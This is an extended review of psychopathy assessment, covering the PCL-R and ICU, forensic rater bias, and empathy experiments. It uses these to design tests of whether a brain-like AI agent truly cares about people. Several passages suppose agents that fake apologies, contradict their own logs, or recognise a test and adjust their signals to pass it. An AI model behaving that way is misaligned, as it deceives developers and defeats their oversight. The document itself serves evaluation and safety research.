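The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by the psychologist Robert Hare, is the most widely used measure of psychopathy, a pattern of traits that includes egocentricity, shallow emotion and lack of empathy. A trained rater interviews an offender, reads his records and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether it does not apply, partly applies or applies to his life as a whole. Total scores range from 0 to 40.

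A score of 30 or more on the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised usually counts as psychopathy. DeMatteo, Hart, Heilbrun and colleagues (2020), in *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised*, call this cut-off arbitrary because most research suggests that people differ in degree rather than falling into two groups. Some Scandinavian researchers use 25, according to *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders*. The 811 men in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* averaged 22.3, so the usual cut-off is only about one standard deviation above their mean.

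Factor 1 covers personality and emotion. Its eight items are superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. Factor 2 covers how a person lives, including impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others and early trouble with the law. Items on promiscuity and many short marriages belong to neither factor.

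A total above 30 does not by itself show that a social drive is missing. Only four items (remorse, affect, empathy and responsibility) directly concern missing moral emotion, and they account for 8 of the 40 points. In principle, a person could score 0 on all four and still reach 32, while someone with the maximum on every Factor 1 item and 0 on the rest would score 16. Such people would be rare because the items tend to correlate.

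The Youth Version, for offenders aged 12 to 18, also has 20 items and uses an interview and records. Its designers rewrote the items that teenagers are too young to meet. For example, the item about short marriages became one about unstable relationships.

The Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits (ICU) is a form with 24 statements that the young person, a parent or a teacher rates from 0 to 3. Its three subscales are callousness, uncaring and unemotional.

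The fourth instrument is a label that clinicians can add to a diagnosis of conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of violating other people's rights or the rules expected for one's age. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, calls this label "with limited prosocial emotions". The child must show at least two of four signs: lack of remorse or guilt, callousness, lack of concern about performance, and shallow affect. As *Cultivating conscience* explains, the signs must have persisted over 12 months in multiple relationships and settings.

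| Instrument | Who supplies the information | Period | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | Trained rater, from an interview and records | Lifetime | Whatever the interview and records cover | 0–40, often cut at 30 |
| Youth Version | Trained rater, from an interview and records | Life so far | Whatever the interview and records cover | 0–40, no standard cut-off |
| ICU | The young person, a parent or a teacher | None fixed | Those the informant knows | 0–72 |
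| Limited prosocial emotions | Clinician, drawing on several informants | 12 months | More than one | Two of four signs |

Informants often disagree. In *I can't feel your face*, a study of young people with conduct disorder, parents' ICU ratings and the young people's own ratings correlated at only .32. Each may see a different side of the child, or one may be mistaken or lying. *Boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* dealt with such differences by using the higher of the parent's and the boy's ratings on each item, so a sign counted even if only one of them reported it.

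That rule would suit a search for agents that seek approval but lack sympathy. Such an agent would treat the foreman well, so only the woman at the next bench would have bad behavior to report. But a single careless or hostile informant can raise a false alarm.

### Knowing a feeling and caring about it

Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling or caring about it. A con man needs cognitive empathy, but affective empathy would hinder him. In Byrnes's terms, cognitive empathy is part of the learned model of the world, while Sympathy Reward should make a person care about a friend's distress.

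Some general questionnaires measure both empathic concern and perspective taking. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis published in the early 1980s, has a separate scale for each. The clinical instruments mainly measure whether a person cares about others.

| Item | Instrument | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| "I am concerned about the feelings of others" | ICU, self-report | Affective empathy |
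| "The feelings of others are unimportant to him/her" | ICU, teacher | Affective empathy |
| "Does not show emotions" | ICU, teacher | Outward expression, which is neither kind |
| Lack of empathy | PCL-R | Mainly affective empathy |
| Manipulation | PCL-R | Cognitive empathy, indirectly, since manipulating people requires some idea of what they feel |
| Tender feelings for the less fortunate | Davis's index | Affective empathy |
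| Trying to see everybody's side of a disagreement | Davis's index | The habit of taking perspectives, which is part of cognitive empathy |

None of these items tests whether the person correctly identifies what someone else feels. That requires a test with correct answers, such as naming the emotion in a photograph. Self-reports also don't measure caring directly, since they record what people believe or are willing to say about themselves, and people can fake their answers.

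The ICU items about outward expression work worst. *Reflexive Gaze Shifts and Fear Recognition Deficits in Children with Callous-Unemotional Traits* reports a Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as a scale's items agree with one another, of .82 for the whole ICU, which is fairly consistent, but only .52 for the unemotional subscale. In *Psychometric Properties of the Original and Short Form of the Inventory*, Colins, Andershed and colleagues (2015) gave the self-report form to 191 detained girls. They found generally weak evidence that it measured what it should, largely because of the unemotional subscale, and dropping that subscale helped. Showing little emotion is therefore poor evidence of indifference, even in humans.

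### Do raters agree?

Researchers measure agreement between raters on the PCL-R with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. The manual reports .86 for a single rating of male offenders, .88 for male forensic patients and .94 for female offenders.

Agreement is much lower in court. DeMatteo and colleagues review 29 American cases in which two evaluators had scored the same man to help decide whether the state could detain him as a sexually violent predator. The two evaluators' scores correlated at .58. Experts for the prosecution gave scores of 30 or above in nearly half of the cases, and experts for the defence did so in fewer than a tenth. In 23 similar cases from Texas, the correlation was .39. The two scores differed by more than six points in 14 of those cases, a gap that measurement error alone should produce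 less than 5% of the time.

These cases do not prove that the experts were biased, because lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way, and cases in which the experts agree may never reach trial. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out both explanations with an experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same four offenders from case files, and led each expert, at random, to believe that they were working for the prosecution or for the defence. Before scoring, each expert met for 10 to 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to lead that side's work.

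In three of the four cases, the experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave significantly higher scores, by 0.55 to 0.85 of a standard deviation. Since all the experts read the same files, the side they were assigned must have caused the difference. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that the team was surprised by how easily the effect appeared.

A company that paid its own staff to rate its agent's remorse would put them under the same pressure, probably for months. Given the experiment, one precaution would be to have raters score logs without knowing who built the agent or what result anyone hopes for.

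Some fieldwork goes better than these trials. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of the checklist in a Mexican prison, cites field results from .45 to .92. The checklist can therefore produce consistent scores outside the laboratory, but a figure from the manual does not guarantee that it will.

### What the scores predict

In 2003, Glenn Walters combined earlier studies and found a correlation of .27 between PCL-R totals and misconduct in institutions, violent or not. In a larger 2005 analysis of 273 results from prisons and psychiatric hospitals, Laura Guy and colleagues found a correlation of .17 for physical violence, compared with about .30 to .35 for typical violence risk assessment tools. If half of all inmates scored high and half of all inmates became violent, a correlation of .17 would mean that about 58% of high scorers became violent, compared with about 42% of low scorers.

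Scores are better at predicting what happens after release. In an early study, Stephen Hart and colleagues followed 231 offenders for three years. By the end, a quarter of the nonpsychopathic men were back in prison, and 80% of the psychopathic men had broken the terms of their release.

The results for the separate factors matter more for studying missing drives. Walters found a correlation with institutional misconduct of .18 for Factor 1 and .27 for Factor 2. Factor 1 holds the items on remorse and empathy, so the part of the checklist closest to a missing social drive is the weaker predictor. Factor 2 partly records past behavior, and past misbehavior tends to predict future misbehavior whatever its cause, but an agent in training may have no such history.

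### The dispute over the checklist

In some American states, jurors who choose between death and life in prison may consider how dangerous the defendant will be, and experts have used PCL-R scores to advise them. The 13 experts behind the 2020 statement concluded that the PCL-R "cannot and should not" be used to predict serious violence in high-security prisons. One of them, Hart, had helped Hare develop a short version of the checklist. The experts accept that scores are associated with rule-breaking in general. But they argue that the association with serious prison violence is negligible, that such violence is rare even among people sentenced to death, and that the word "psychopath" may make jurors more willing to choose execution.

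Within months, Olver and colleagues (2020) defended the checklist in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*. They questioned the statement's data and its evidence on reliability, presented new analyses, and objected that the statement extended beyond death-penalty cases to institutional violence in general. DeMatteo and colleagues answered in *Death Is Different* (2020), and Hare, Olver and colleagues replied in *The PCL–R and capital sentencing*. The defenders have a reasonable point about reliability, since poor scoring by partisan experts is partly the courts' fault and trained raters elsewhere agree well. But even if every rater agreed, the checklist would only weakly predict serious violence in prison.

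In a 2020 review, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths found little support for the claims that people whom the checklist identifies as psychopaths are unusually dangerous, untreatable or without a conscience. Larsen reached a similar conclusion after reading decades of Canadian research, according to the University of Toronto, where he works. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he argues that the legal system has misused the diagnosis, and he describes the book as partly activism.

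One answer to such reviews is that the checklist's cut-off admits false positives. If a fair number of the people who score above 30 have an ordinary capacity for concern, studies that compare the group with other prisoners will find small differences, even if some of its members do lack a conscience. This defends the concept of psychopathy but makes the checklist less credible. It also makes it harder to check a new machine test by trying it on people the checklist identifies as psychopaths, because nobody could say with confidence which of them lack the drive.

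### Can psychopathic offenders tell what is morally wrong?

Another test, the moral/conventional task, measures moral knowledge directly. A person hears about various wrongs and says whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three agree that talking in class, a conventional wrong, is fine if the teacher permits it, but deny that permission makes hitting, a moral wrong, acceptable.

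In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that a small sample of psychopathic offenders did not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention. They tended to say that none of the acts he listed would be acceptable, whoever allowed them. One might instead expect people without a conscience to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules. The usual explanation was that the offenders lacked empathy. On this view, hitting is wrong even without a rule because it hurts the victim, so a person unmoved by pain would see only a list of forbidden acts.

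But an offender in custody also has an obvious reason to condemn every act. Blair's participants rated each act separately, so someone who could not tell moral transgressions from conventional ones would give the same answers as someone who could but wanted to look reformed.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the format to make such strategic answers harder. They tested 109 incarcerated offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group outside prison. Participants had to divide the acts between the two kinds, so they could not call every act a moral wrong. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. The researchers concluded that the data are insufficient to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

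Results from other moral tests are similar. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas in which harming one person saves several, and others asked people to rank reasons for a moral decision. Psychopathy correlated at .16 with unusual choices in the dilemmas and at .10 with less mature reasoning, so it accounted for about 3% and 1% of the differences between people. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged such dilemmas much as other people did, and suggested that these offenders know right from wrong but do not care.

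"They know and do not care" fits most of this evidence but slightly oversimplifies it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some participants what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ somewhat on both questions. The wording of the questions also matters. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and found that psychopathic traits did affect judgments when the questions were about causing distress.

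Age may also make a difference. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a broader range of unusual moral reasoning in juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits than in adults. It suggests that adults' reasoning may have matured, or that adults have learned to present themselves better. If adults have only learned to present themselves better, a test that caught the problem early in an agent's training could miss it later.

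Passing the moral/conventional task is therefore weak evidence of a working social drive, since an indifferent AGI could learn from books that hitting is worse than talking in class. Failing is also ambiguous, because an agent that condemned every act on the list might not understand the distinction, or might have learned that testers like strict answers. In the second case, the result would reflect its wish for approval more than its sympathy. Repeating the task in the forced-choice format would help distinguish these explanations.

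### Which items make sense for an artificial agent

A tester could use individual checklist items even if the total score were useless. The interpretations below are inferences from what the items require.

| Item | What it could mean for an agent in training |
|---|---|
| Lack of remorse or guilt | After harming someone by accident, it does nothing to repair the damage or avoid a repeat unless told to |
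| Lack of empathy | It ignores distress that it has noticed and could easily relieve |
| Lying, manipulation | Its statements contradict its own logs in ways that benefit it |
| Failure to accept responsibility | It blames a tool or another agent for an error that the logs trace to it |
| Grandiosity | It claims more ability than its measured performance supports |
| Superficial charm, shallow affect | Very little, because training and engineering decide how it sounds |
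| Impulsivity, irresponsibility | Poor planning or unreliable work, with no clear link to social drives |
| Living off others | Nothing, since every agent runs on someone else's electricity |
| Many short marriages, promiscuity | Nothing |

The remaining items are mostly from Factor 1. They would still need the controls that developmental psychologists use, and an apology would be very weak evidence, since an agent could produce a good one on request.

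For some items, the direction of scoring is doubtful when the test is applied to an AGI. The checklist adds points for a lack of realistic long-term goals, which in a person is a sign of a disordered life. But an AGI with detailed long-term goals of its own could worry its developers much more than one with none. Lack of concern about performance, one of the four signs in DSM-5, has the same problem. An agent trained to maximise a score would care a great deal about performance, whether or not it cared about people.

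The cut-off would not carry over either. Any meaning a total of 30 has comes from researchers' comparisons of thousands of prisoners, and no such comparison group exists for agents. The items already had to change a lot for the Youth Version to fit 14-year-olds, and they would probably have to change more for an agent without parents, friends or a school.

A prison psychologist has to base a "lifetime" rating on patchy files and the prisoner's own account, while a developer could keep a complete record of everything an agent did in training. Raters could score the agent from that record alone, as researchers already do with some offenders. Leaving out the interview would also remove the agent's best opportunity to charm the rater. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* reports good agreement between PCL-R ratings made with and without an interview, although ratings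 from files can be slightly low for high-scoring people.

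## Laboratory measures of spontaneous response

Even a long prison file contains only what other people noticed and wrote down. Laboratory researchers try to measure the drive more directly by recording how people respond in the first seconds after seeing someone in trouble, and they favour responses that are hard to control.

- *Pupil size.* If the light stays constant, pupils widen when a person becomes aroused, whether the cause is pleasant or unpleasant.
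- *Skin conductance.* Arousal makes the palms sweat slightly, and sweat lets a weak electric current pass more easily.
- *Gaze.* An eye tracker records where someone looks and for how long.
- *Brain activity.* Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) follows changes in blood oxygen, which give a rough and slightly delayed picture of which regions are working harder.

Most of these measures require no words or actions, so a shy toddler who would freeze in a comforting task can still give a clear result. They have also long been used in research on adults, and *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (2026) connects much of that research with Robert Hare's checklist. The measures' common weakness is that arousal and attention have many causes besides sympathy.

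### Toddlers' pupils when a man needs help

A toddler who hands a man his marker might want him to have it or might want credit for helping. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) separated the two motives in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* by letting someone else help.

Thirty-six two-year-olds looked through what seemed to be the window of a small house and saw a film of a man who dropped the last can for his tower, or the crayon he was drawing with. Parents then carried them inside, where the same man sat reaching for the object. Twelve children could move freely, and ten gave it to him on both visits. Parents held back the other 24. For half of these children, a second adult picked up the object, and for the rest nobody did. An eye tracker measured the children's pupils before and after each visit, while they looked at the same pattern of coloured bubbles.

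The children's pupils widened by about 11% when nobody helped the man, and by about 4% when either the child or the other adult helped him. So arousal still rose when the man was helped, but by less, and who helped him made no detectable difference. If the children had wanted credit for helping, their arousal should have stayed high when the other adult helped. Annoyance at being held back cannot explain the result either, since parents also held back the children who saw the other adult help.

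The helping tasks could not have shown this, because observers have no behaviour to score when a child cannot act. But the result does not prove that the children cared about the man. Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017) point out in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation* that the other motives proposed for toddlers' helping, such as wanting to join in or liking things in order, also leave the child nothing to do once anybody picks up the can. The effort of keeping an unfinished action in mind also widens the pupils.

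Two later experiments give mixed evidence. Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*, found that more aroused toddlers were quicker to help. In a second test with 64 children, arousal rose when one adult responded to another's need in the wrong way, but not in a control without the social element, which counts against a simple liking for order. However, as Pletti and colleagues note, the man being helped in the first test needed only six of the 12 objects on the floor. Arousal predicted how soon a child picked up any object, whether or not the man needed it, and children kept going after they had collected all six, so they may have thought it was a game.

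In a further experiment by Hepach's group, children believed they had spilled water on an adult's things. Their pupils stayed wider if another adult handed over a towel than if they did it themselves, so this time it mattered who helped. The researchers interpreted this as guilt, while Pletti and colleagues see concern about consequences for oneself. Byrnes's model could accommodate both findings. Sympathy Reward would respond when the man got his crayon, whoever gave it to him, while Approval Reward would give a child who had caused the damage a reason to repair it in person. That explanation is untested, and nobody had directly repeated any of these experiments when Pletti and colleagues wrote.

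### Distress pictures and frightened faces

Skin conductance can show whether seeing another person suffer affects the viewer's body. In 1999, James Blair reported that children with psychopathic tendencies had weaker skin conductance responses to pictures of people in distress than other children did. Adults with psychopathy also respond less to others' distress, according to *Dissecting empathy*.

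A weak response to a crying face could reflect either a specific loss of empathy or low arousal in general. *Impaired Empathy Versus General Hypoemotionality in Frontotemporal Dementia* describes this difficulty in interpreting patients' skin conductance. Researchers can address it by also showing pictures that threaten the viewer, such as a snarling dog. Someone who reacts to the dog but not to the crying face has a specific loss of empathy. In a machine built on Byrnes's model, the same comparison would help engineers decide whether to examine the arousal setting or the parts that detect another person's displeasure.

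Gaze studies suggest that some failures begin even earlier. In 2006, Mark Dadds and colleagues tested how well boys from the general population recognised fear in faces. *Emotion Processing in Children with Conduct Problems and Callous-Unemotional Traits* gives the correlations between callous-unemotional traits and accuracy.

| What the boys had to do | Correlation with accuracy for fear |
|---|---|
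| Look at the face as they liked | −.36 |
| Look at the eyes | .05 |
| Look at the mouth | −.24 |

The more callous boys were worse at recognising fear until someone told them to look at the eyes. They could recognise fear from the eyes, but apparently did not look at them enough without prompting. In a later study by Dadds's group, children with more callous traits looked at the eyes of fearful faces less often and for less time, which supports this explanation. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*, a systematic review, also supports it.

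Recognising fear is only cognitive empathy, but attention could matter for caring too. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* describes an argument, which Dadds shares, that an early failure of social attention leads to further errors as empathy develops. Byrnes's model makes this somewhat plausible, because a child who seldom looked at eyes would give their predictors fewer chances to learn. But the evidence is correlational, and a child might avoid people's eyes because they cared little about people.

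### Offenders who watch and offenders who try to feel

If an instruction can restore recognition, it might also restore some of the feeling. Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues tested this in a three-part experiment in 2013, scanning the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people.

1. Participants watched short clips of two hands, in which one touched the other in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. As Medical Xpress (2013) reports, the researchers asked them to watch as they would watch a favourite film.
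2. Participants watched such clips while trying to feel with the people in them.
3. Participants experienced similar touches on their own hands.

In the third part, the researchers located the brain regions that became active when a person was touched. They could then measure how strongly the same regions responded when someone else was touched, which they call vicarious activation.

When participants watched the clips without instructions, the offenders showed less activity in these regions than the comparison group did. When the researchers told everyone to empathise with the people in the clips, the difference between the groups shrank markedly. The uninstructed viewing had to come first because participants who had already practised empathising might have kept doing it.

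Yandell reports in *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* that Keysers told BBC News such offenders have "a switch to turn [empathy] on and off", which seems to be off by default. Keysers and Gazzola later refined the idea by distinguishing the ability to empathise from the propensity to do so. They proposed that propensity might best predict whether a person will make a sacrifice to help someone else. On their view, an offender could have a nearly normal capacity for empathy and seldom use it. The workshop agent that frees the woman's hand only when asked would be in the same position.

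The proposal about costly helping is a hypothesis. Brain activity in a scanner does not show that an offender would give up anything to help the person on the screen. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes the interpretation as somewhat speculative because the findings are purely neural. Offenders who tried to empathise might also have thought harder about the other person's pain without feeling anything.

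Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, tried to address that last possibility by asking people to strengthen their own emotions. They scanned 67 people on probation or parole in New Mexico, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Each participant saw 54 unpleasant pictures, such as snakes, dead bodies and people crying, and 18 neutral ones. Before each picture, a one-word instruction appeared on the screen, meaning that they should watch naturally, increase whatever they felt, or decrease it.

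On the natural trials, the high scorers responded less than the others in several regions, including the left insula, which is active in many emotional states. When they tried to increase their emotions, they no longer responded less than the other groups in any region, and their activity roughly matched that of low scorers who were just watching. Mental effort could explain some of this increase, but trying to decrease an emotion also takes effort, and the left insula was more active when participants tried to increase an emotion than when they tried to decrease one.

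The participants also rated their feelings after each picture, and those ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. A questionnaire may have missed a real difference in spontaneous emotion, or the difference in brain activity may have had little to do with what people felt. The pictures of snakes and spiders add to the doubt, because responses to them have no bearing on sympathy.

### Results that do not fit

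A larger study suggests instead that an instruction does not remove the deficit. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored 30 or more on the psychopathy checklist. They concluded that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in the high scorers. The more of the checklist's interpersonal and emotional traits a prisoner had, the less his amygdala and insula responded as he imagined the other person's pain.

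Imagining someone's pain may be a different task from trying to feel with them, which could explain part of the disagreement. But *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* also reports a weaker response under instruction outside prison. Electrodes recorded the brain activity of 100 female students as they looked at pictures of injuries. More callous students showed a weaker response when they imagined the injury happening to another person, but not when they imagined it happening to themselves.

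Researchers disagree about how psychopathic offenders respond when they simply watch other people. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* reports that brain regions that handle movement and bodily sensation responded less in 19 offenders than in other men to almost all the emotional expressions they saw or heard. By contrast, *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* reports that violent film scenes produced stronger activity in psychopathic offenders, including in the insula on both sides. They may have found the violence interesting, but insula activity alone does not show whether a viewer feels sympathy, excitement or disgust.

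Decety and colleagues found that, among the high scorers, those with more of the interpersonal and emotional traits responded more strongly in the ventral striatum when they imagined others in pain. That region helps process reward, so the response might reflect pleasure at suffering, the "wrong sign" fault. But the ventral striatum responds to many things, and inferring a particular feeling from activity in a brain region is unreliable.

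### Seeing what someone else sees

Response times and errors, which can be measured without a scanner, also provide evidence for a gap between capacity and propensity. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, used a computer game to study men in prison. According to Medical Xpress (2018), players sometimes had to take and sometimes had to ignore the perspective of an avatar dressed as an inmate.

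The game is a version of the dot perspective-taking task, which *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* explains. An avatar stands in a room with dots on the walls. Suppose there are three dots and the avatar faces a wall with two. A player asked how many dots he himself sees should answer "three", but most people are slower or make more mistakes than when the avatar also sees three, because the avatar's view interferes even though it is irrelevant. When players have to answer for the avatar, their own view interferes.

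Psychopathic prisoners performed much like other prisoners when they had to take the avatar's perspective. When they answered from their own perspective, the avatar's view did not interfere in the usual way. Prisoners who showed less interference also tended to have more assault charges. So the psychopathic men could take another's perspective when asked, but seemed not to do so automatically.

The interference may not require any idea of what the avatar sees, because an avatar facing a wall draws attention to that wall, much as an arrow would. Tracking how many dots someone can see is also very different from being bothered that he is hurt. Still, the pattern resembles the one Meffert's group found with a very different method. *Rational, emotional, or both?* draws the same distinction from a wider set of studies, in which people with psychopathic traits do well on tasks that require perspective-taking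 and considerably worse on tasks that leave it optional.

A poor spontaneous response is not specific to psychopathy, however. In *Reply*, Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) discuss data on autism, where vicarious activation can be fairly normal with an instruction and abnormal without one. Autistic people are not callous as a group, so finding this pattern in a machine would not show that the machine was indifferent.

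### Small samples and selective reviews

Scanning prisoners is difficult and expensive, so the groups are often small. The functional studies listed in *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* include three with 8, 10 and 14 psychopathic offenders. Small groups especially weaken claims of normal capacity, because those claims rest on finding no difference. A single comparison of 15 high scorers with 52 others, the group sizes in Shane and Groat's study, would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more often than not.

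Reviews can make a mixed literature look consistent. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) examined 38 studies that compared the size or shape of brain regions with PCL-R scores. Of the 791 results in those studies, 64% were null, meaning no significant difference or association. In 45 reviews that covered such studies, only 9% of the 1,001 results mentioned were null.

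Jalava and colleagues looked at brain structure and deliberately left out functional studies such as Meffert's, because the tasks vary too much to compare. Their result is a reason to distrust summaries of the field, but it does not show that the experiments on empathy are wrong. Real differences may still exist even though most of the results were null. Of the results, 36% reached the usual level of significance, whereas about 5% would do so by chance if no real differences existed and researchers reported everything. Selective publication could account for some of that excess.

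### Watching before asking

In both the hand-clip and the dot experiments, the offenders would have looked almost normal if they had been tested only under instruction. In Dadds's study, an examiner who told every boy to look at the eyes would have found no link between callousness and fear recognition. A tester who asks a machine how the injured woman feels, or tells it to consider her feelings, would make the same mistake.

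A safer procedure follows the order used in Meffert's study. The tester first gives the agent another task, lets the accident happen nearby and records the response. The tester repeats the scene with an instruction only later. A weak response that becomes normal with the instruction suggests a problem of propensity, while a weak response both times suggests something more basic. Running both versions in a simulation takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the findings about psychopathy turn out to be partly wrong.

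The instruction should also change one thing at a time. "Look at her hand" directs only the agent's attention. "Help her" tells it what to do, and "imagine how she feels" could produce a response that would never occur in ordinary work.

### Reading an agent's reward signal

In a brain-like AGI, designers could log the reward signal itself instead of relying on indirect signs such as pupil size. If they had written Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward as separate parts of the code, they could log each one separately. The signal's sign would also distinguish reward from penalty, whereas wide pupils may mean either pleasure or distress.

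No brain-like AGI exists to test, but the 2012 pupil experiment suggests a design. A woman at the next bench traps her hand, and then either nobody frees her, a colleague frees her, or the agent frees her. The table gives the results that Byrnes's model seems to predict.

| Agent | Nobody frees her | A colleague frees her | The agent frees her as the foreman watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drives work | Penalty continues | Penalty stops | Penalty stops, and approval adds a reward |
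| Both drives absent | No social reward or penalty | No social reward or penalty | No social reward or penalty |
| Sympathy has the wrong sign | Reward continues | Reward stops | Reward from her pain stops |
| Approval-seeking without sympathy | No penalty for her pain | No penalty for her pain | Reward from the foreman's approval only |

In the last column, three of the four agents might receive some reward, and all four might make the same hand movements. The first two columns distinguish the agents better because an agent can't earn credit in them.

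A flat log would still be ambiguous, since the agent may not have noticed the accident. Following Dadds, the tester could then direct the agent's attention to the woman's hand. If a penalty appears, the sympathy circuit works and the agent had not been attending to her. If the log stays flat even though the agent can report that she is in pain, the fault is probably in the predictors or the circuit that should turn that knowledge into a penalty.

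A penalty at the right moment is not conclusive either, because the learned predictor that triggers it may be responding to something other than the victim's pain. To check, engineers would have to examine the agent's internal representations, the patterns of activity that carry its beliefs. They could train a small program, called a probe, to detect from these patterns whether the agent believes someone is in pain. Like brain scans, probes can mislead. A probe that works on shouting victims may have learned to detect shouting, and even an accurate one may pick up information that the agent never uses. A stronger test would be to alter the pattern for "she is in pain", leave the sound of her voice unchanged, and see whether the penalty changes.

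Reward logs can also fail to distinguish a working drive from a missing one, and no probe of the sympathy circuit would fix this. An agent with a working drive could learn to avoid the penalty by keeping its attention on the parts it is sorting, so its log would contain few penalties, like that of an agent that felt nothing. Designers would need to record how often the agent attends to people in trouble as well as what happens when it does.

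An agent may partly control even a signal that looks involuntary. Shane and Groat's participants changed their brain activity in response to an instruction word on a screen, with no advice on how to do it. An agent that recognised a test could perhaps do something similar by calling up thoughts that trigger the penalty. The most informative logs would therefore come from ordinary working days, when the agent has no reason to think anyone is measuring its sympathy.

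## Long-term studies and natural cases of missing drives or missing care

Even a log from an ordinary working day shows only how an agent responds now. Developers deciding whether to continue a training run also need to know how the agent will respond later and, if it will respond badly, what to change. Psychologists have followed thousands of children for years to answer similar questions. A few of those children grew up without ordinary care or with early brain damage, which helps distinguish one cause from another.

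### Toddlers who disregard distress

In *Early concern and disregard for others as predictors of antisocial behavior*, Rhee, Friedman and colleagues (2013) studied 956 same-sex twins in Colorado. When the twins were between 14 and 36 months old, researchers observed how they reacted to other people's distress, and their mothers rated them. Parents then reported on antisocial behaviour at ages 4 to 12, teachers at ages 7 to 12, and the twins themselves at 17.

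The researchers scored concern and disregard separately. Disregard is an active response, such as anger or amusement at the person in distress, not just a lack of concern. Observed disregard predicted antisocial behaviour in all three informants' reports, including the twins' own reports 14 years later. With concern held constant, a child one standard deviation above average in disregard tended to score 0.58 standard deviations above average on a factor that combined the later reports.

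That is a strong association for a measure taken in toddlerhood, but combining informants removes some of the error in each report. A single observation would predict a single teacher's opinion less well. Mothers' ratings of disregard predicted what parents reported later, but that link may partly reflect a mother's settled view of her child.

Low concern did not predict antisocial behaviour, regardless of who measured it. *The association between toddlerhood empathy deficits and antisocial personality disorder symptoms* (Rhee, Woodward and colleagues, 2020) found that when the twins were 23, early disregard predicted symptoms of antisocial personality disorder, an adult diagnosis for persistent violation of other people's rights, but lack of concern again did not. Disregard also predicted the interpersonal and emotional half of a self-report psychopathy scale, but not the half about impulsivity.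 Poor self-control therefore probably doesn't fully explain why some toddlers reacted badly to distress.

Active disregard looks like a drive with the wrong sign, and low concern looks like an absent or weak one. The twin results are not enough reason for a tester to worry only about an agent that enjoys an accident and ignore one that carries on working. Toddlers who show little concern are a mixed group, and counting shy or unconvinced children with truly indifferent ones would hide any link between indifference and antisocial behaviour. Antisocial behaviour was also the outcome measured, and someone who never comforts anybody may still not behave antisocially.

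Low early kindness seems to predict low later kindness better than it predicts later harm. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* found that early kindness did not protect children from later aggression once the analysis accounted for gender and social disadvantage. But when children shared more with their peers at 18 months, their parents reported fewer uncaring traits at age 7.

### How many callous children stay callous

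Callous behaviour at age 3 predicts later callous-unemotional traits and more persistent conduct problems, according to *Annual Research Review*. In one group of low-income families, conduct problems decreased between ages 2 and 4 in most children but increased in the more callous ones.

Individual children's scores still change a lot over time. *Clinical Characteristics of Preschool Children with Oppositional Defiant Disorder and Callous-Unemotional Traits* reports an intraclass correlation of .40 between total scores at ages 3 and 5. The correlation was only .03 for the unemotional subscale, which is the weakest part of the questionnaire in other studies too. In *Predictors and outcomes of joint trajectories of callous-unemotional traits and conduct problems*, Fontaine, McCrory and colleagues (2011) used teachers' ratings of 9,578 twins from age 7 to 12 and found four paths: stable high,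 stable low, increasing and decreasing.

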